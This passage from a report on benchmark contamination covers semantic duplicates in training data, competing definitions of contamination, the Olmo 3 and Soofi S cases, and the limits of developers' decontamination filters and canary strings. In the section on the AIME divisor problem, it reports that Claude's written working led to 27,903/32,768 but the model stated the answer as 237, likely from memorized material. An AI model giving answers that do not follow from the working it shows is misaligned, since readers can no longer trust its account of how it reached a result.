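| Qwen3-8B | Unseen | 51.2 | 59.0 | 68.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Seen | 55.5 | 62.3 | 77.6 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Unseen | 55.1 | 63.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 |

Semantic duplicates raised accuracy on unseen mysteries by 11.4, 9.9 and 11.4 points compared with the runs without duplicates. The abstract of the paper's earlier version gave 13 to 19 points, but its main text had the lower figures. All three gains are statistically significant, though for Olmo only narrowly (p = 0.037, meaning a difference this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time if the duplicates had no effect).

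When trained on exact copies instead, both Qwen models memorized the seen mysteries almost perfectly, but they did about as well on unseen mysteries as when trained on semantic duplicates. Olmo did not improve on unseen mysteries after training on exact copies. This could reflect a real difference between the two kinds of duplicate, or it could be chance (p = 0.084).

The dose of duplicates was probably unrealistically high for benchmarks less commonplace than MBPP. The researchers consider their estimate conservative because their judge missed some duplicates. But they derived it from MBPP's short, standard programming exercises and applied it to mysteries that have no natural duplicates in Olmo 3's data. If each of MBPP's 257 test tasks had four duplicates per 10,000 training examples, the duplicates would make up about a tenth of all the training data, unless many texts matched several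 tasks at once.

The models also made ten passes through the data, so they trained on duplicates of each seen mystery 40 times in all. After five passes, the duplicates had not helped Olmo on unseen mysteries (56.5, against 57.4 without them). Olmo trained with duplicates later led by 11 points, but more than half of that lead arose because the model trained without them fell from 57.4 to 51.0. The evidence from Qwen3.5 is stronger, because the model trained with duplicates already led by 12.6 points after five passes and kept most of that lead.

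Olmo 3 also started at 50%, the score expected from guessing between two suspects. The ordinary fine-tuning examples contained no mysteries like these, so only the models trained on duplicates had practice with them. As in the first MuSR experiment, that practice could explain the whole gain on unseen items.

A few copies probably matter less during pretraining. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) trained language models from scratch on data with benchmark items mixed in. The more other text a model trained on, the less the contamination affected its score, because the model gradually forgot the items. In Schaeffer and colleagues' pretraining runs with copies of MATH, fresh text similarly reduced the effect of contamination, and larger models lost the benefit more readily. Fine-tuning comes near the end of training, which leaves much less time for forgetting, so a duplicate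 in fine-tuning data is likely to do more harm than the same text in pretraining data.

### Practice without leaked questions

Training data can include the same type of problem as a benchmark without containing any of its items or duplicates of them. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. The term covers any use of knowledge about the test's tasks during training, such as adding question-and-answer data to pretraining or choosing pretraining data by its effect on benchmark scores. They say explicitly that they don't consider it malpractice.

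Training on data that resembles a benchmark's tasks can have a large effect on scores. "Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence" compared 56 base models, some trained before November 2023 and some after, when developers had begun to report this practice. With the same amount of training computation, the newer models scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K.

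Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 math problems for GSM8K. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the gap between them shrank to half a percentage point on each benchmark.

Fine-tuning some of the older models on the practice material also created the gap. These models scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K than the same models without that training. Giving both groups more of the same training removed the difference.

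Leaked questions could explain the newer models' advantage, so the researchers varied the format of the test. ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, normally don't include a list of options in the prompt. The evaluator checks which answer the model rates as the most likely continuation of the question. In this format, the newer models had no advantage. When the same questions came with a list of options, as in MMLU, the newer models were ahead by about as much as they were on MMLU itself. Their lead on MMLU disappeared when the researchers removed the list.

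If the newer models had mainly memorized MMLU's questions, a change of format should not have given them a similar lead on ARC-Challenge. The newer models seem to have become better at multiple-choice tests without knowing much more. Most of these models' developers kept their training data secret, so this is an inference, though a fairly convincing one.

This kind of practice can change which model looks best. After all the models received the same fine-tuning, they moved an average of 7.7 places in the GSM8K ranking of 56 models, and one moved 21 places. On MMLU, the average was 4.8 places.

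*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) does not necessarily contradict this, because memorized wording may change few rankings even if unequal practice changes many. The study measures contamination as the drop in a model's accuracy when the questions are paraphrased, minus the same drop for an uncontaminated Llama 2 model. It then compares the models' rankings on the original and paraphrased questions. A model that depends on the exact wording would lose places on the paraphrases, but one with extra practice on the type of problem would do well on both versions, as Olmo did on both halves of MuSR. The study also ranked the models on synthetic questions, but practice could raise those scores too.

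Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that an evaluator could give every model the same practice before the test, rather than forbid practice. They compare this to altitude training, which gave some runners an advantage at the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City and which the organizers afterwards let everyone do. Giving models the same practice takes computation and requires suitable material, which is not available for every task. It makes the comparison between models fairer, but it doesn't show how any of them would do on an unfamiliar kind of problem.

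### Same meaning or same solution?

Researchers agree that a copied test question is contamination, but they disagree about what else counts. Cheng and colleagues note in their survey that Yang's team already counted test questions that had been translated or reworded with synonyms. Under that definition, the training text must have the same meaning as the test item. Spiesberger instead counts a training problem as contamination if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item.

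*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues for a still broader view, which counts as contamination a model's exposure to any closely related information sufficient to point to the answer, including discussions and fragments of solutions.

The choice between these definitions changes the results a great deal. Spiesberger and colleagues had a language model sort 2,350 of the duplicate pairs they had found for the two programming benchmarks:

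| Relation to the test item | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly word for word | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| Reworded | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| In another programming language | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| In another human language | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| Opposite problem, same logic | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| More general problem | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| Different problem, same algorithm | 63.2% | 42.9% |

Copies, rewordings and translations make up only 27% of the CodeForces pairs and 30% of the MBPP pairs. Defining contamination by meaning would exclude nearly all the other pairs. The largest group consists of different problems with the same algorithm. None of the training experiments isolated this group, so there is no direct evidence of how much those texts raise scores.

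#### The same problem with other numbers

Yang and colleagues could not settle whether one pair of similar GSM8K problems counts as contamination. In the test problem, Emil is 19. When he turns 24, he will be half his father's age and twice his brother's, and the solver has to add the father's and brother's present ages. In the training problem, Diane is 16, and when she turns 30, she will be half one person's age and twice another's.

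If n is the person's present age and a is the later age, the other two will then be 2a and a/2. Both are a − n years younger now, so the sum of their present ages is

2a + a/2 − 2(a − n) = a/2 + 2n

The sum is 12 + 38 = 50 for Emil and 15 + 32 = 47 for Diane. The questions have different answers, so they don't have the same meaning. But anyone who has learned to solve Diane's problem can solve Emil's.

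Whether a training text enables a language model to solve a test item depends on what the model learns from it. Yang and colleagues expect models to memorize solutions in the training text and generalize poorly, as Schaeffer's tiny models did with MATH. A more capable model might learn the method from the same text. A judge that reads only the training text and the test item therefore has to guess what a model would learn.

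Diane's problem comes from GSM8K's published training set. If training on it counts as contamination, developers can contaminate a model by using that set as intended.

#### The Reuben sandwich

One MMLU question asks which meat is on a traditional Reuben sandwich. FLAN, a collection of fine-tuning data, has a short passage listing the sandwich's ingredients, including corned beef, followed by a question about what the meat is. Yang and colleagues count this as a rephrased sample.

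Suppose the training text contained only the passage, without the test question. Under a definition based on meaning, it would not be a duplicate. It would still be enough to answer the question, so the broad definition in *Silicon Bureaucracy* would seem to include it. But MMLU largely tests knowledge, and models get their knowledge from passages like this one. If developers removed every text that states a tested fact, models could only guess at the answers.

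Training on a reworded test question distorts a model's MMLU score even if the question contains no more information than an encyclopedia passage about the same fact. MMLU's 14,042 questions are a sample, and the score is meant to measure how well a model would answer similar questions. An encyclopedia covers the ingredients of many dishes, whether or not MMLU asks about them, but reworded test questions cover only the facts that MMLU happens to test. A model that trains on them will therefore score higher on MMLU than on other questions of the same kind.

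Comparing Spiesberger's seen and unseen halves measures this distortion directly. On MBPP, training on exact copies raised the score on the seen half by 14 points more than on the unseen half, so the seen-half score no longer represented performance on other MBPP tasks. MuSR showed no such difference, so its score still represented performance on murder mysteries of that type, but it had become a worse guide to reasoning in general.

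#### A general problem that includes the test item

One CodeForces item asks how many triangular pieces a cook can cut from a polygon-shaped cake using only a given set of corners. Olmo 3's training data contains a harder version, in which the solver may choose up to y additional corners. Setting y to 0 gives the test item. The wording and the task differ, but a correct program for the harder version would pass the test without changes, so it makes sense to treat the training text as a duplicate.

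An MBPP example is less clear. The test item is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. The matching training text is a standard exercise in finding the largest sum of any run of adjacent numbers in a list. A program written for the exercise also solves the test item if the solver first replaces each 0 with +1 and each 1 with −1. The judge labeled the pair a duplicate, but noticing that replacement may be the hardest part of the test item, and the training text doesn't include it. Counting exercises like this as contamination would mean counting much of an ordinary programming course as well.

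#### The right problem with a bad solution

A text can also have the same meaning as a test item without helping anyone solve it. In one CodeForces item, the task is to count the strings t for which a given text can be split into copies of t and the single letter "a". Olmo 3's fine-tuning data restates the problem almost exactly, and the judge labeled the pair "exact". But the solution in the training data tries every substring, which is far too slow to pass because the text can have 200,000 letters and therefore about 20 billion substrings.

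If contamination is defined by meaning, this text is plainly contamination. Spiesberger's definition also includes it, since that definition refers to learning to solve the problem and not to the solution supplied. Yet a model that learned this solution would fail the test item. A developer cleaning data before training should remove the text anyway, because keeping it offers little benefit. Anyone judging a score after training would be wrong to assume that this text had raised it.

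#### Judging by the effect on the model

Another approach tests whether the model understands the questions it answers, regardless of the form of the training text. *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers* (2024) proposes replacing the wrong options of a multiple-choice question with correct answers to other questions. These options are usually irrelevant to the question, so a model that understands the question should score higher, but one that has memorized the benchmark may choose wrongly because it has memorized every option as a correct answer.

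This test could distinguish a model that learned a method from one that learned answers, which reading the training data can't do. But it needs a trained model, so it can't help decide what to remove before training. It would also probably not detect the kind of gain Olmo made on MuSR, where the model did learn to solve new mysteries.

### If practice is the aim of training

Spiesberger and colleagues discuss what they call a fundamental objection to their project, which is that developers may not need models that can handle unfamiliar kinds of problems if they can put every common task into the training data. Someone who wants a program to flatten a nested list doesn't care whether the model has seen a thousand similar programs. On this view, duplicates of common tasks belong in the training data, and a higher score correctly reflects the model's improvement at those tasks.

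The researchers accept much of this, but give two replies. First, developers who train this way should say so, because people interpreting a test score usually assume that the training data and the test are separate. Second, even a model that interpolates perfectly between familiar examples may fail on problems outside their range, so a score earned through practice on similar problems does not measure performance on new ones.

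Each side is right about a different use of a score. Someone choosing a model for routine programming can reasonably rely on a high MBPP score, even if the training data contained many equivalent exercises, as long as the model can also do routine tasks that MBPP left out. The same score is poor evidence that the model can reason through a problem unlike any in its training data. Researchers who use rising benchmark scores to measure general progress in AI need evidence of that ability. Spiesberger and colleagues argue that benchmark gains are partly shallow, but they warn against reading their results as showing that the gains are illusory.

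To help readers tell the difference, they recommend that developers also report scores on a control benchmark from the same field, one on which the model clearly does better than guessing. If only the main benchmark improves, the generalization is probably shallow. The control also needs a contamination check. For example, HumanEval would be a risky control for MBPP because several public training sets contain rephrased HumanEval tasks.

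Developers who search their own data can also use a judge that labels paraphrases and shared methods separately, as NVIDIA's does, and publish a count for each. Readers who care about routine tasks could then discount only the test items with copies or rewordings in the training data. Those interested in unfamiliar problems could also discount items whose solution appeared there in another form.

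## How much rephrased test material is in real training data?

Searches of public training data have found duplicates for anywhere from none to all of a benchmark's items. The result depends on the benchmark, the dataset, what the researchers counted as a match, and how far they searched. Most of these counts come from open datasets, because few developers of leading models let outsiders see their training data.

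### The first counts

In 2023, Yang and colleagues ran their LLM decontaminator on eleven public datasets:

| Training data | Benchmark | Items with a match | Share of the benchmark | Matches per 100,000 training texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Stack (4 GB sample) | HumanEval | 31 of 164 | 18.9% | 6 |
| StarCoder-Data (2.4 GB sample) | HumanEval | 26 of 164 | 15.9% | 5 |
| CodeExercise-Python | HumanEval | 26 of 164 | 15.9% | 96 |
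| CodeAlpaca | HumanEval | 21 of 164 | 12.8% | 105 |
| RedPajama (16 GB sample) | HumanEval | 14 of 164 | 8.5% | 1 |
| Evol-Instruct-Code | HumanEval | 13 of 164 | 7.9% | 17 |
| Rosetta Code | HumanEval | 4 of 164 | 2.4% | 94 |
| MATHInstruct | MATH | 769 of 5,000 | 15.4% | 294 |
| MATH's own training set | MATH | 79 of 5,000 | 1.6% | 1,053 |
| FLAN (reasoning subset) | MMLU | 76 of 14,042 | 0.5% | 41 |
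| WizardLM-Evol-Instruct | MMLU | 75 of 14,042 | 0.5% | 52 |

The Stack, StarCoder-Data and RedPajama are large pretraining datasets, so the researchers searched only samples of them. The counts of rephrased test material also include some word-for-word copies.

The percentages are shares of the benchmark, not of the training data. In the sample of The Stack, 31 of HumanEval's 164 tasks (18.9%) had a match. If each task matched a different text, the matching texts made up only 0.006% of the 500,000 in the sample. Benchmarks are so small that a few dozen texts can cover a good part of one. Recalling all 31 solutions could raise a model's HumanEval score by at most 18.9 percentage points. To decontaminate the data, a developer could delete every matching text without noticeably shrinking the dataset.

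In one matched pair, the MATH test problem "How many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11?" appears in the MATH training set as "How many positive 3-digit numbers are divisible by 11?" Training on the MATH training set exposes a model to dozens of reworded test problems. MATHInstruct, a much larger collection that includes material from MATH, had almost ten times as many matches. MATH's training set can account for only a small part of these, so most of the test problems probably entered MATHInstruct some other way.

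The low figures for MMLU are less certain. GPT-4 judged one candidate from FLAN for each of the 14,042 questions. If it wrongly accepted 0.5% of these candidates, it would produce about 70 false matches, nearly as many as the 76 it found. The question about the Reuben sandwich is a real match, but there may not be many others. The same error rate would add less than one false match for HumanEval, so it can't explain the counts there.

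The sample from The Stack was about 0.1% of the 3-terabyte collection, and the rest probably contains matches for many more tasks. But the number of matches doesn't depend only on size. The RedPajama sample was four times as large as the one from The Stack but had fewer than half as many matches.

Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024) also studied programming benchmarks, in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*. According to Spiesberger and colleagues, Riddell's team searched 155 GB of text for items from MBPP and HumanEval, compared how often each item was duplicated with how well models did on it, and found that models did better on the duplicated items. This is some evidence that duplication raises scores, but common tasks are probably both easier and more often duplicated, which would produce the same pattern even if duplication had no effect.

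### Olmo 3

The most thorough public search so far is the one that Spiesberger and colleagues ran on Olmo 3's data in 2026. The latest version of their paper gives these figures:

| Benchmark | Items | Items with a duplicate | Kind of duplicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 257 | 100% | Semantic |
| CodeForces | 468 | 75.9% | Semantic |
| ZebraLogic | 1,000 | At least 49.5% | Exact |
| MuSR | 250 | None found | – |

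The MBPP and CodeForces figures come from the 100 closest matches in each of five training datasets. For MBPP, the researchers also drew 100 matches at random from the closest 0.1% in each dataset. They still found duplicates for all but one of the tasks (99.6%). An MBPP task evidently has so many duplicates that a random draw from this broader group almost always includes one.

All five datasets, which include both pretraining and fine-tuning data, contained duplicates of MBPP tasks and CodeForces problems. The CodeForces duplicates were most common in the main pretraining data and in two of the three fine-tuning sets. A developer who checked only the fine-tuning data would therefore miss many duplicates.

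Easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have a duplicate. This is expected if most duplicates are coincidental, because easy problems tend to need standard algorithms that many other exercises also use. Such exercises can count as duplicates under the researchers' definition even if they pose a different problem.

The Olmo team had already filtered its data for copied benchmark items. To see whether other developers' filters would have done better, Spiesberger and colleagues ran several published methods on the duplicate pairs they had confirmed:

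| Method | CodeForces pairs removed | MBPP pairs removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's 50-character search | 6.5% | 0.3% |
| GPT-3's 13-gram search | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Olmo 3's own method | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's method | 0.8% | Under 0.1% |
| All the tested methods together | 10.9% | 0.6% |

These percentages understate how useful string filters are, because the Olmo team's filter had presumably removed many obvious copies before the search began. They still show that more filters of the same kind would have missed nearly all the remaining duplicates.

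### The copied logic puzzles

The ZebraLogic finding differs because it involves exact copies. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic's puzzles, with their solutions, in a dataset of about 169,000 prompts used for Olmo 3's reinforcement learning. In this last stage of training, the model attempts problems and is rewarded for correct answers. The 49.5% figure is a minimum because the researchers checked only the ten closest texts for each puzzle. For larger puzzles, with grids of 4×4 and up, the share was 70% or more.

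Olmo 3's developers had published a ZebraLogic score for the model, and they corrected the error after the researchers reported it. An ordinary string search would have found the copies if it had covered both this benchmark and this dataset.

It is hard to tell how much the copies helped. Olmo 3 scored 18% on ZebraLogic after the first stage of fine-tuning, 28.4% after the second and 32.9% after reinforcement learning. The researchers found no ZebraLogic duplicates in the second stage's data, so they attribute that gain to better reasoning in general. They think the final 4.5-point gain is probably due to the copied puzzles. But the larger, second-stage gain came without any copies, and reinforcement learning on other problems might well have raised the score by a few points. A better test would compare the gains on copied and uncopied puzzles of the same size.

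### Why the counts are hard to compare

It would be a mistake to conclude that contamination rose from 18.9% in 2023 to 100% in 2026. The two main studies differ in almost every respect:

| | Yang and colleagues | Spiesberger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a match | A text with the same meaning in other words, another language or other code | A problem that teaches a model enough to solve the test item |
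| Texts checked per item | One, at least for CodeAlpaca and FLAN | Up to 500 for programming tasks |
| Text searched | About 23 GB, from many datasets | About 260 GB, from one model's training data |
| Benchmarks | HumanEval, MATH and MMLU | MBPP, CodeForces, ZebraLogic and MuSR |

The studies cannot be compared directly because they have no benchmark in common. Search depth also affects the results, since Spiesberger and colleagues would have reported 28.4% for CodeForces if they had checked only the closest matches.

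The effect of the broader definition is harder to calculate because a problem can have several duplicates. Suppose that a quarter of the CodeForces duplicates were copies, rewordings or translations. If no problem had more than one duplicate, a quarter of the 75.9%, or about 19% of all the problems, would have a duplicate in the narrower sense. The true figure could be well above 19%, because a problem with ten duplicates counts as contaminated under the narrower definition if even one of them is a rewording. It could also be lower, if a few popular problems account for most of the rewordings.

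### Are the Olmo 3 figures too low?

Spiesberger and colleagues call their figures lower bounds, partly because their judge missed some duplicates and partly because a deeper search would have found more. The most important reason is probably that they searched only 1% of the pretraining data. If a benchmark item has d duplicates in the full data, and each has a 1% chance of being in the sample, the chance that the sample contains at least one is

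1 − 0.99ᵈ

If an item has ten duplicates, the chance that at least one appears in the searched data is about 10%. The chance reaches 50% at 69 duplicates. The CodeForces problems with no known duplicate could therefore have dozens in the unsearched data.

The same formula helps interpret the MuSR result. The researchers found no duplicates of its murder mysteries, or even similar problems, in the fine-tuning data or the pretraining sample. They searched all the fine-tuning data, so that finding is fairly strong. If the full pretraining data contained 300 matching texts, the sample would have included at least one with 95% probability. The full data therefore probably contain fewer than 300 such texts for the whole benchmark, assuming the search would have recognized them. That is a small number for a corpus of this size, but the result doesn't rule out some matches.

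False matches, by contrast, inflate the figures. If the two Gemini judges together wrongly accepted one in 1,000 non-duplicates, and errors were independent across candidates, a CodeForces problem with 500 candidates and no real duplicate would have a 39% chance of at least one false match. The figure of 75.9% is therefore a lower bound only if false matches added fewer problems than the search missed. This seems likely given how little of the pretraining data the researchers searched, but they have not measured the judges' combined error rate on the candidates. The MBPP figure is more reliable because about 40% of the closest 0.1% of texts were duplicates, so a few errors would make no difference.

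Other models' data may contain more duplicates than Olmo 3's. Spiesberger and colleagues point out that Olmo 3's pretraining data contain relatively little deliberately reworded text.

### How synthetic data brings in test items

Synthetic data can contain reworded test items even when nobody intended to include them. This can happen in at least three ways.

A language model may produce a test item when a developer asks it for new exercises. CodeAlpaca consists of 20,000 programming instructions that an OpenAI model wrote, and Yang and colleagues found matches for 21 HumanEval tasks among them. One HumanEval task asks for a function that adds the numbers from 1 to n, and a CodeAlpaca prompt asks for the same thing in clumsier English. HumanEval may have been in the OpenAI model's training data, but this exercise is so standard that the model could also have produced it independently. A search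 of the dataset can't show which explanation is right, and the answer hardly matters for the HumanEval score of a model trained on CodeAlpaca.

Developers also use language models to reword web pages, along with any test questions on them, and such text now makes up a large part of some training sets. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) lists all the sources used to train Soofi S, a model from a German consortium. Synthetic web text, such as reworded pages and questions and answers based on them, made up 30% of the mixture for the first and longest phase of training. The mixture also included English web pages machine-translated into German and programs translated between programming languages.

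Nothing in the list suggests that these sources contain test items. But rewording, translation and conversion to another programming language are the changes that Yang and colleagues used to hide test items from string searches. A developer should search the original text before rewording it, because the same search afterwards would miss most of the copies, and there might be several copies of each test item.

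Finally, some developers have a model rephrase the training set that comes with a benchmark, to get more data like it. Droste and colleagues mention similar data in the training of Olmo 3 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3. This is a legitimate use of a training set, but any test problems in it, like the 79 that Yang and colleagues found in MATH's training set, will be rephrased too. Developers can also misidentify which part of a benchmark is for training, as the Soofi S team did for four benchmarks.

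### How GPQA got into Soofi S

Soofi S uses about 3.2 billion of its 31.6 billion parameters for each token. Its developers trained it on nearly 27 trillion tokens between March and May 2026. For the second phase of training, they created QA-base, a dataset that was supposed to contain rephrased versions of the training sets of 25 benchmarks, in English and German.

GPQA, one of these benchmarks, has no training set. Its creators published all the questions as a single file for evaluation, and Hugging Face labels such a file "train" by default. The program that assembled QA-base selected files by their labels, so it included the GPQA test questions, even those in the harder GPQA Diamond subset. The team then trained on paraphrases of these questions in English and in machine-translated German.

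QA-base made up only about 0.05% of the second phase's mixture, and GPQA was only part of QA-base. But the team gave the dataset a weight of ten epochs, so the model went through it about ten times in each language, far more often than a model would normally see a stray copy on a web page. This exposure also came late in training, which left the model less time to forget the questions.

The developers did not detect the problem in their checks during training or in their evaluation. Droste and colleagues report that the GPQA Diamond score rose from 32.3 to 43.4 during the second phase. This didn't look suspicious, because the increase was gradual and other scores rose too. HumanEval went up by 18.3 points, and the science and technology part of MMLU by 9.0. Part of the 11.1-point rise on GPQA Diamond may reflect real improvement, since the model was also training on much scientific and mathematical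 material. Measuring that part would require a second model trained on the same data without the leaked questions.

People outside the project found the questions shortly after the release by reading QA-base. The team had published the dataset, although the model's Hugging Face page, Soofi-Project's *Soofi S Base*, describes the model as a closed beta. The developers then checked all of QA-base and found that the program had made the same mistake with three other benchmarks: TruthfulQA, BLiMP and the Inverse Scaling tasks. They had not published scores on those three, but disclosed the problem so that nobody else would take a high score on them at face value.

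In the July 2026 revision of their report, Droste and colleagues removed the GPQA Diamond results and recalculated every model's averages. They also released a corrected version of QA-base. But the model had already trained on the questions, so its scores on all four benchmarks remain unreliable.

The team has addressed the cause by selecting files from a list based on each benchmark's original publication instead of by label. It also searches the final training mixture for n-grams from every benchmark it uses for evaluation. That search is a sensible precaution against verbatim copies, but it would probably have missed most of the paraphrased GPQA questions, and almost certainly the German ones.

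## What do AI developers check, and can outsiders verify it?

People outside the Soofi S project could find the leaked GPQA questions because the team had published the dataset. For models with secret training data, readers have only the company's own account of its checks. Some companies describe their filters over several pages, while others write one sentence about them or don't mention them.

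### Anthropic's filters

One of the fuller accounts from a company with secret data is Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5. A system card is the document that a company publishes about a model's training, abilities and risks. Anthropic ran three filters over the training data:

- **Exact matches.** Anthropic removed any document that contained five or more question-and-answer pairs from a benchmark word for word. It considers this effective for multiple-choice benchmarks such as MMLU and GPQA.
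- **Partial matches.** For benchmarks with longer items, it compared runs of 20 tokens and removed documents that had more than 40% of these runs in common with a benchmark.
- **Canary strings.** Some benchmark authors put a distinctive string of characters in their files as a request not to train on them. Anthropic removed documents that contained such a string, and sometimes whole collections of related documents.

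The five-pair rule keeps pages, such as research papers, that quote a question or two as an example. But it would also keep 50 web pages with four questions each, which together could hold all 198 questions of GPQA Diamond.

Light editing can also easily get a text past the 40% rule. A text of 200 tokens contains 181 runs of 20. Changing one token breaks up to 20 runs, so six well-placed changes can break 120 and leave 61 intact, or 34%. The card doesn't specify whether the 40% is a share of the runs in the document or in the benchmark item. If it is a share of those in the document, a long page could contain a complete item and still pass.

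After filtering, Anthropic's staff searched the remaining data by hand for descriptions, questions and answers from the benchmarks they planned to report. They found little contamination for many of these benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam, but some test material remained in the data.

### A correct answer from incorrect working

The clearest sign of the surviving material came from the model's answers to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students. One question asks for the probability that a random subset of the divisors of 2025 has a least common multiple of 2025. The solver has to write the probability as a fraction m/n in lowest terms and give m + n.

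Since 2025 = 3⁴ × 5², it has 15 divisors, which form 2¹⁵ = 32,768 subsets. The least common multiple is 2025 only if at least one chosen number contains the full 3⁴ and at least one contains the full 5². Of the 15 divisors, 12 lack the full 3⁴, 10 lack the full 5², and 8 lack both. The number of suitable subsets is therefore

2¹⁵ − 2¹² − 2¹⁰ + 2⁸ = 27,904

The probability is 27,904/32,768 = 109/128, and the answer is 109 + 128 = 237.

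Claude reached 27,904, but then subtracted 1 for the empty set, which the formula had already excluded. This gave 27,903/32,768, which Claude correctly said was in lowest terms. The numerator and denominator add up to 60,671, but Claude wrote that their sum was 237.

Memorization is the more likely explanation, because Anthropic then searched the training data and found reworded AIME questions, official solutions and answers written by language models. Still, the model may have corrected its slip without writing the correction down. Anthropic notes that its filters can miss such documents because of differences in formatting. The filters would also have missed most rewordings, because none of them checks for similar meaning.

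### What later system cards disclose

Three months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 referred readers to the earlier description of the filters. The model scored 99.79% on AIME 2025. Anthropic warned that contamination may have inflated this score, but readers can't estimate by how much from the warning.

By September 2026, Anthropic's reporting had changed. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, has no section on decontamination. The card's account of the training data mentions only general cleaning methods, such as removing repeated text. Anthropic may still run the same filters, but the card doesn't describe them.

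The list of capability tests also no longer includes AIME, GPQA Diamond or SWE-bench Verified. The newer tests include DeepSWE, whose creators wrote its 113 programming tasks from scratch to avoid contamination. But AIME had also become too easy to distinguish the best models, so contamination may not be why it was dropped.

Even new benchmarks can overlap with training data. ArXivMath takes its problems each month from the abstracts of recently posted mathematics papers. Mythos 5.1 scored 91.3% on the 49 problems from June 2026, compared with 86.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But the training data for Mythos 5.1 ran to June 2026, so it may include some of the same abstracts. Anthropic says it did not check this and can't rule out contamination.

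Two or three leaked answers could account for the whole lead over GPT-5.6 Sol. Checking for leaks would also have been unusually simple. Each problem comes from a known abstract, so a developer could use ordinary string matching to find any of the 49 texts that were in the training data.

The data and training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions diverse datasets and a filtering process that, among other things, reduces personal information, but it does not mention a search for benchmark items. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 mentions a semantic check but gives no details, so a reader can't tell whether it would find a translated question or only a close paraphrase.

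Open developers disclose much more. The Olmo 3 team published its search tool, settings and training data, and NVIDIA published the labels its judge uses and the results of a test with planted duplicates. Outsiders can use this information to work out what these methods miss, which they can't do when a developer describes its method in only a phrase.

### How well do the published filters work?

Outsiders can rebuild filters that developers have described. Spiesberger and colleagues did this to test the filters on the duplicates in Olmo 3's data. Combined, the filters removed only 10.9% of the duplicate pairs for CodeForces and 0.6% of those for MBPP.

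The test also covered two standard methods developers use to find near-copies. One compares whole documents by the share of short word sequences they have in common, and it removed under 0.1% of the pairs even when the researchers combined it with a 13-gram search. The other finds copied programs with renamed variables, and it removed 0.2% of the MBPP pairs.

These numbers look terrible partly because a filter that looks for copied text could not have caught most of the pairs. Judging by the sample that Spiesberger's team sorted by type, a perfect search for copies would have removed only about 15% of the CodeForces pairs and 2% of the MBPP pairs. If the filters removed mostly near-copies, the combined methods found roughly 70% of the copies among the CodeForces pairs and a quarter of those among the MBPP pairs.

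Some of the results also depend on the test's design. Anthropic's filters removed only 0.78% of the CodeForces pairs, far fewer than OpenAI's older 50-character search. But Anthropic's rule for exact matches requires five question-and-answer pairs in one document, so the rule could not flag anything in a test that compares one training text with one benchmark item.

A rebuilt version of Olmo 3's own method removed 5.83% of the CodeForces pairs from data that the Olmo team had already filtered. If the team had applied exactly the same method to all this data with CodeForces in its index, nothing should have been left to remove. Either the team's filter had not covered this benchmark everywhere, or the rebuilt version differs from the original.

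Developers built the filters to remove copies, so it would be unfair to call them broken for missing a different problem that uses the same algorithm. But the misses matter when a developer cites filtering as a reason to trust a score. The 10.9% figure means that nearly nine in ten of the known CodeForces duplicates would have remained in the training data after every published filter in the test had run. A developer's statement that it decontaminated its data therefore covers copied text, not reworded questions or shared solutions.

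### Canary strings

Canary strings let developers filter out benchmark documents without matching them against the benchmark's text, so developers don't need a copy of the benchmark or even to know that it exists. BIG-bench, a large collection of language-model tests, introduced the idea in 2022. Its creators put a unique random string in its files and asked developers to discard any document that contained it. Several later benchmarks included BIG-bench's string in their own files so that existing filters would remove them too.

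The method depends on people copying the string along with the questions. Someone who posts a single question on a forum will probably leave it out, and so will a program that rewrites web pages. The method also doesn't work for tests that never included a string.

Canary strings also depend on developers to filter on them, and Google does not do this for Gemini. It instead removes text that contains known benchmark questions, whether or not the string is present. This can catch the forum post, but it misses any benchmark whose questions Google has not listed. It may also keep pages that discuss a benchmark's answers without quoting its questions. The two methods fail in different cases, and searching for a fixed string takes very little computation, so a developer could easily use both.

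Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 can reproduce the BIG-bench string, as GPT-4 and earlier Claude models could. A random string of that length is impossible to guess, so these models must have trained on text that contained it. Google's policy explains this for Gemini, but it is harder to explain for Claude Opus 4.5 because Anthropic reports that it filtered on that string.

A model that can recite a canary string may have learned it from an article about canary strings, since such articles sometimes print one. Reciting the string is therefore good evidence that some documents containing it got past the developer's filter, or that the developer had no such filter, but weak evidence that any test questions were in the training data.

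Developers still recommend canary strings. Anthropic asks people who run public tests to attach them to the models' responses as well as to the questions, because the AIME material it found included model-written answers. OpenAI suggests that benchmark authors also protect their files with a password. A password keeps ordinary web crawlers from collecting the original file, but it can't stop someone from unlocking the file and posting its contents.

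### Scores on the clean subset

A developer who finds benchmark items in the data after training can still report the score on the clean subset, as OpenAI did for GPT-3. Meta's report on Llama 3 calls the difference between the full score and the clean-subset score an estimated performance gain. The accuracy of this estimate depends on how well the search separates contaminated items from clean ones.

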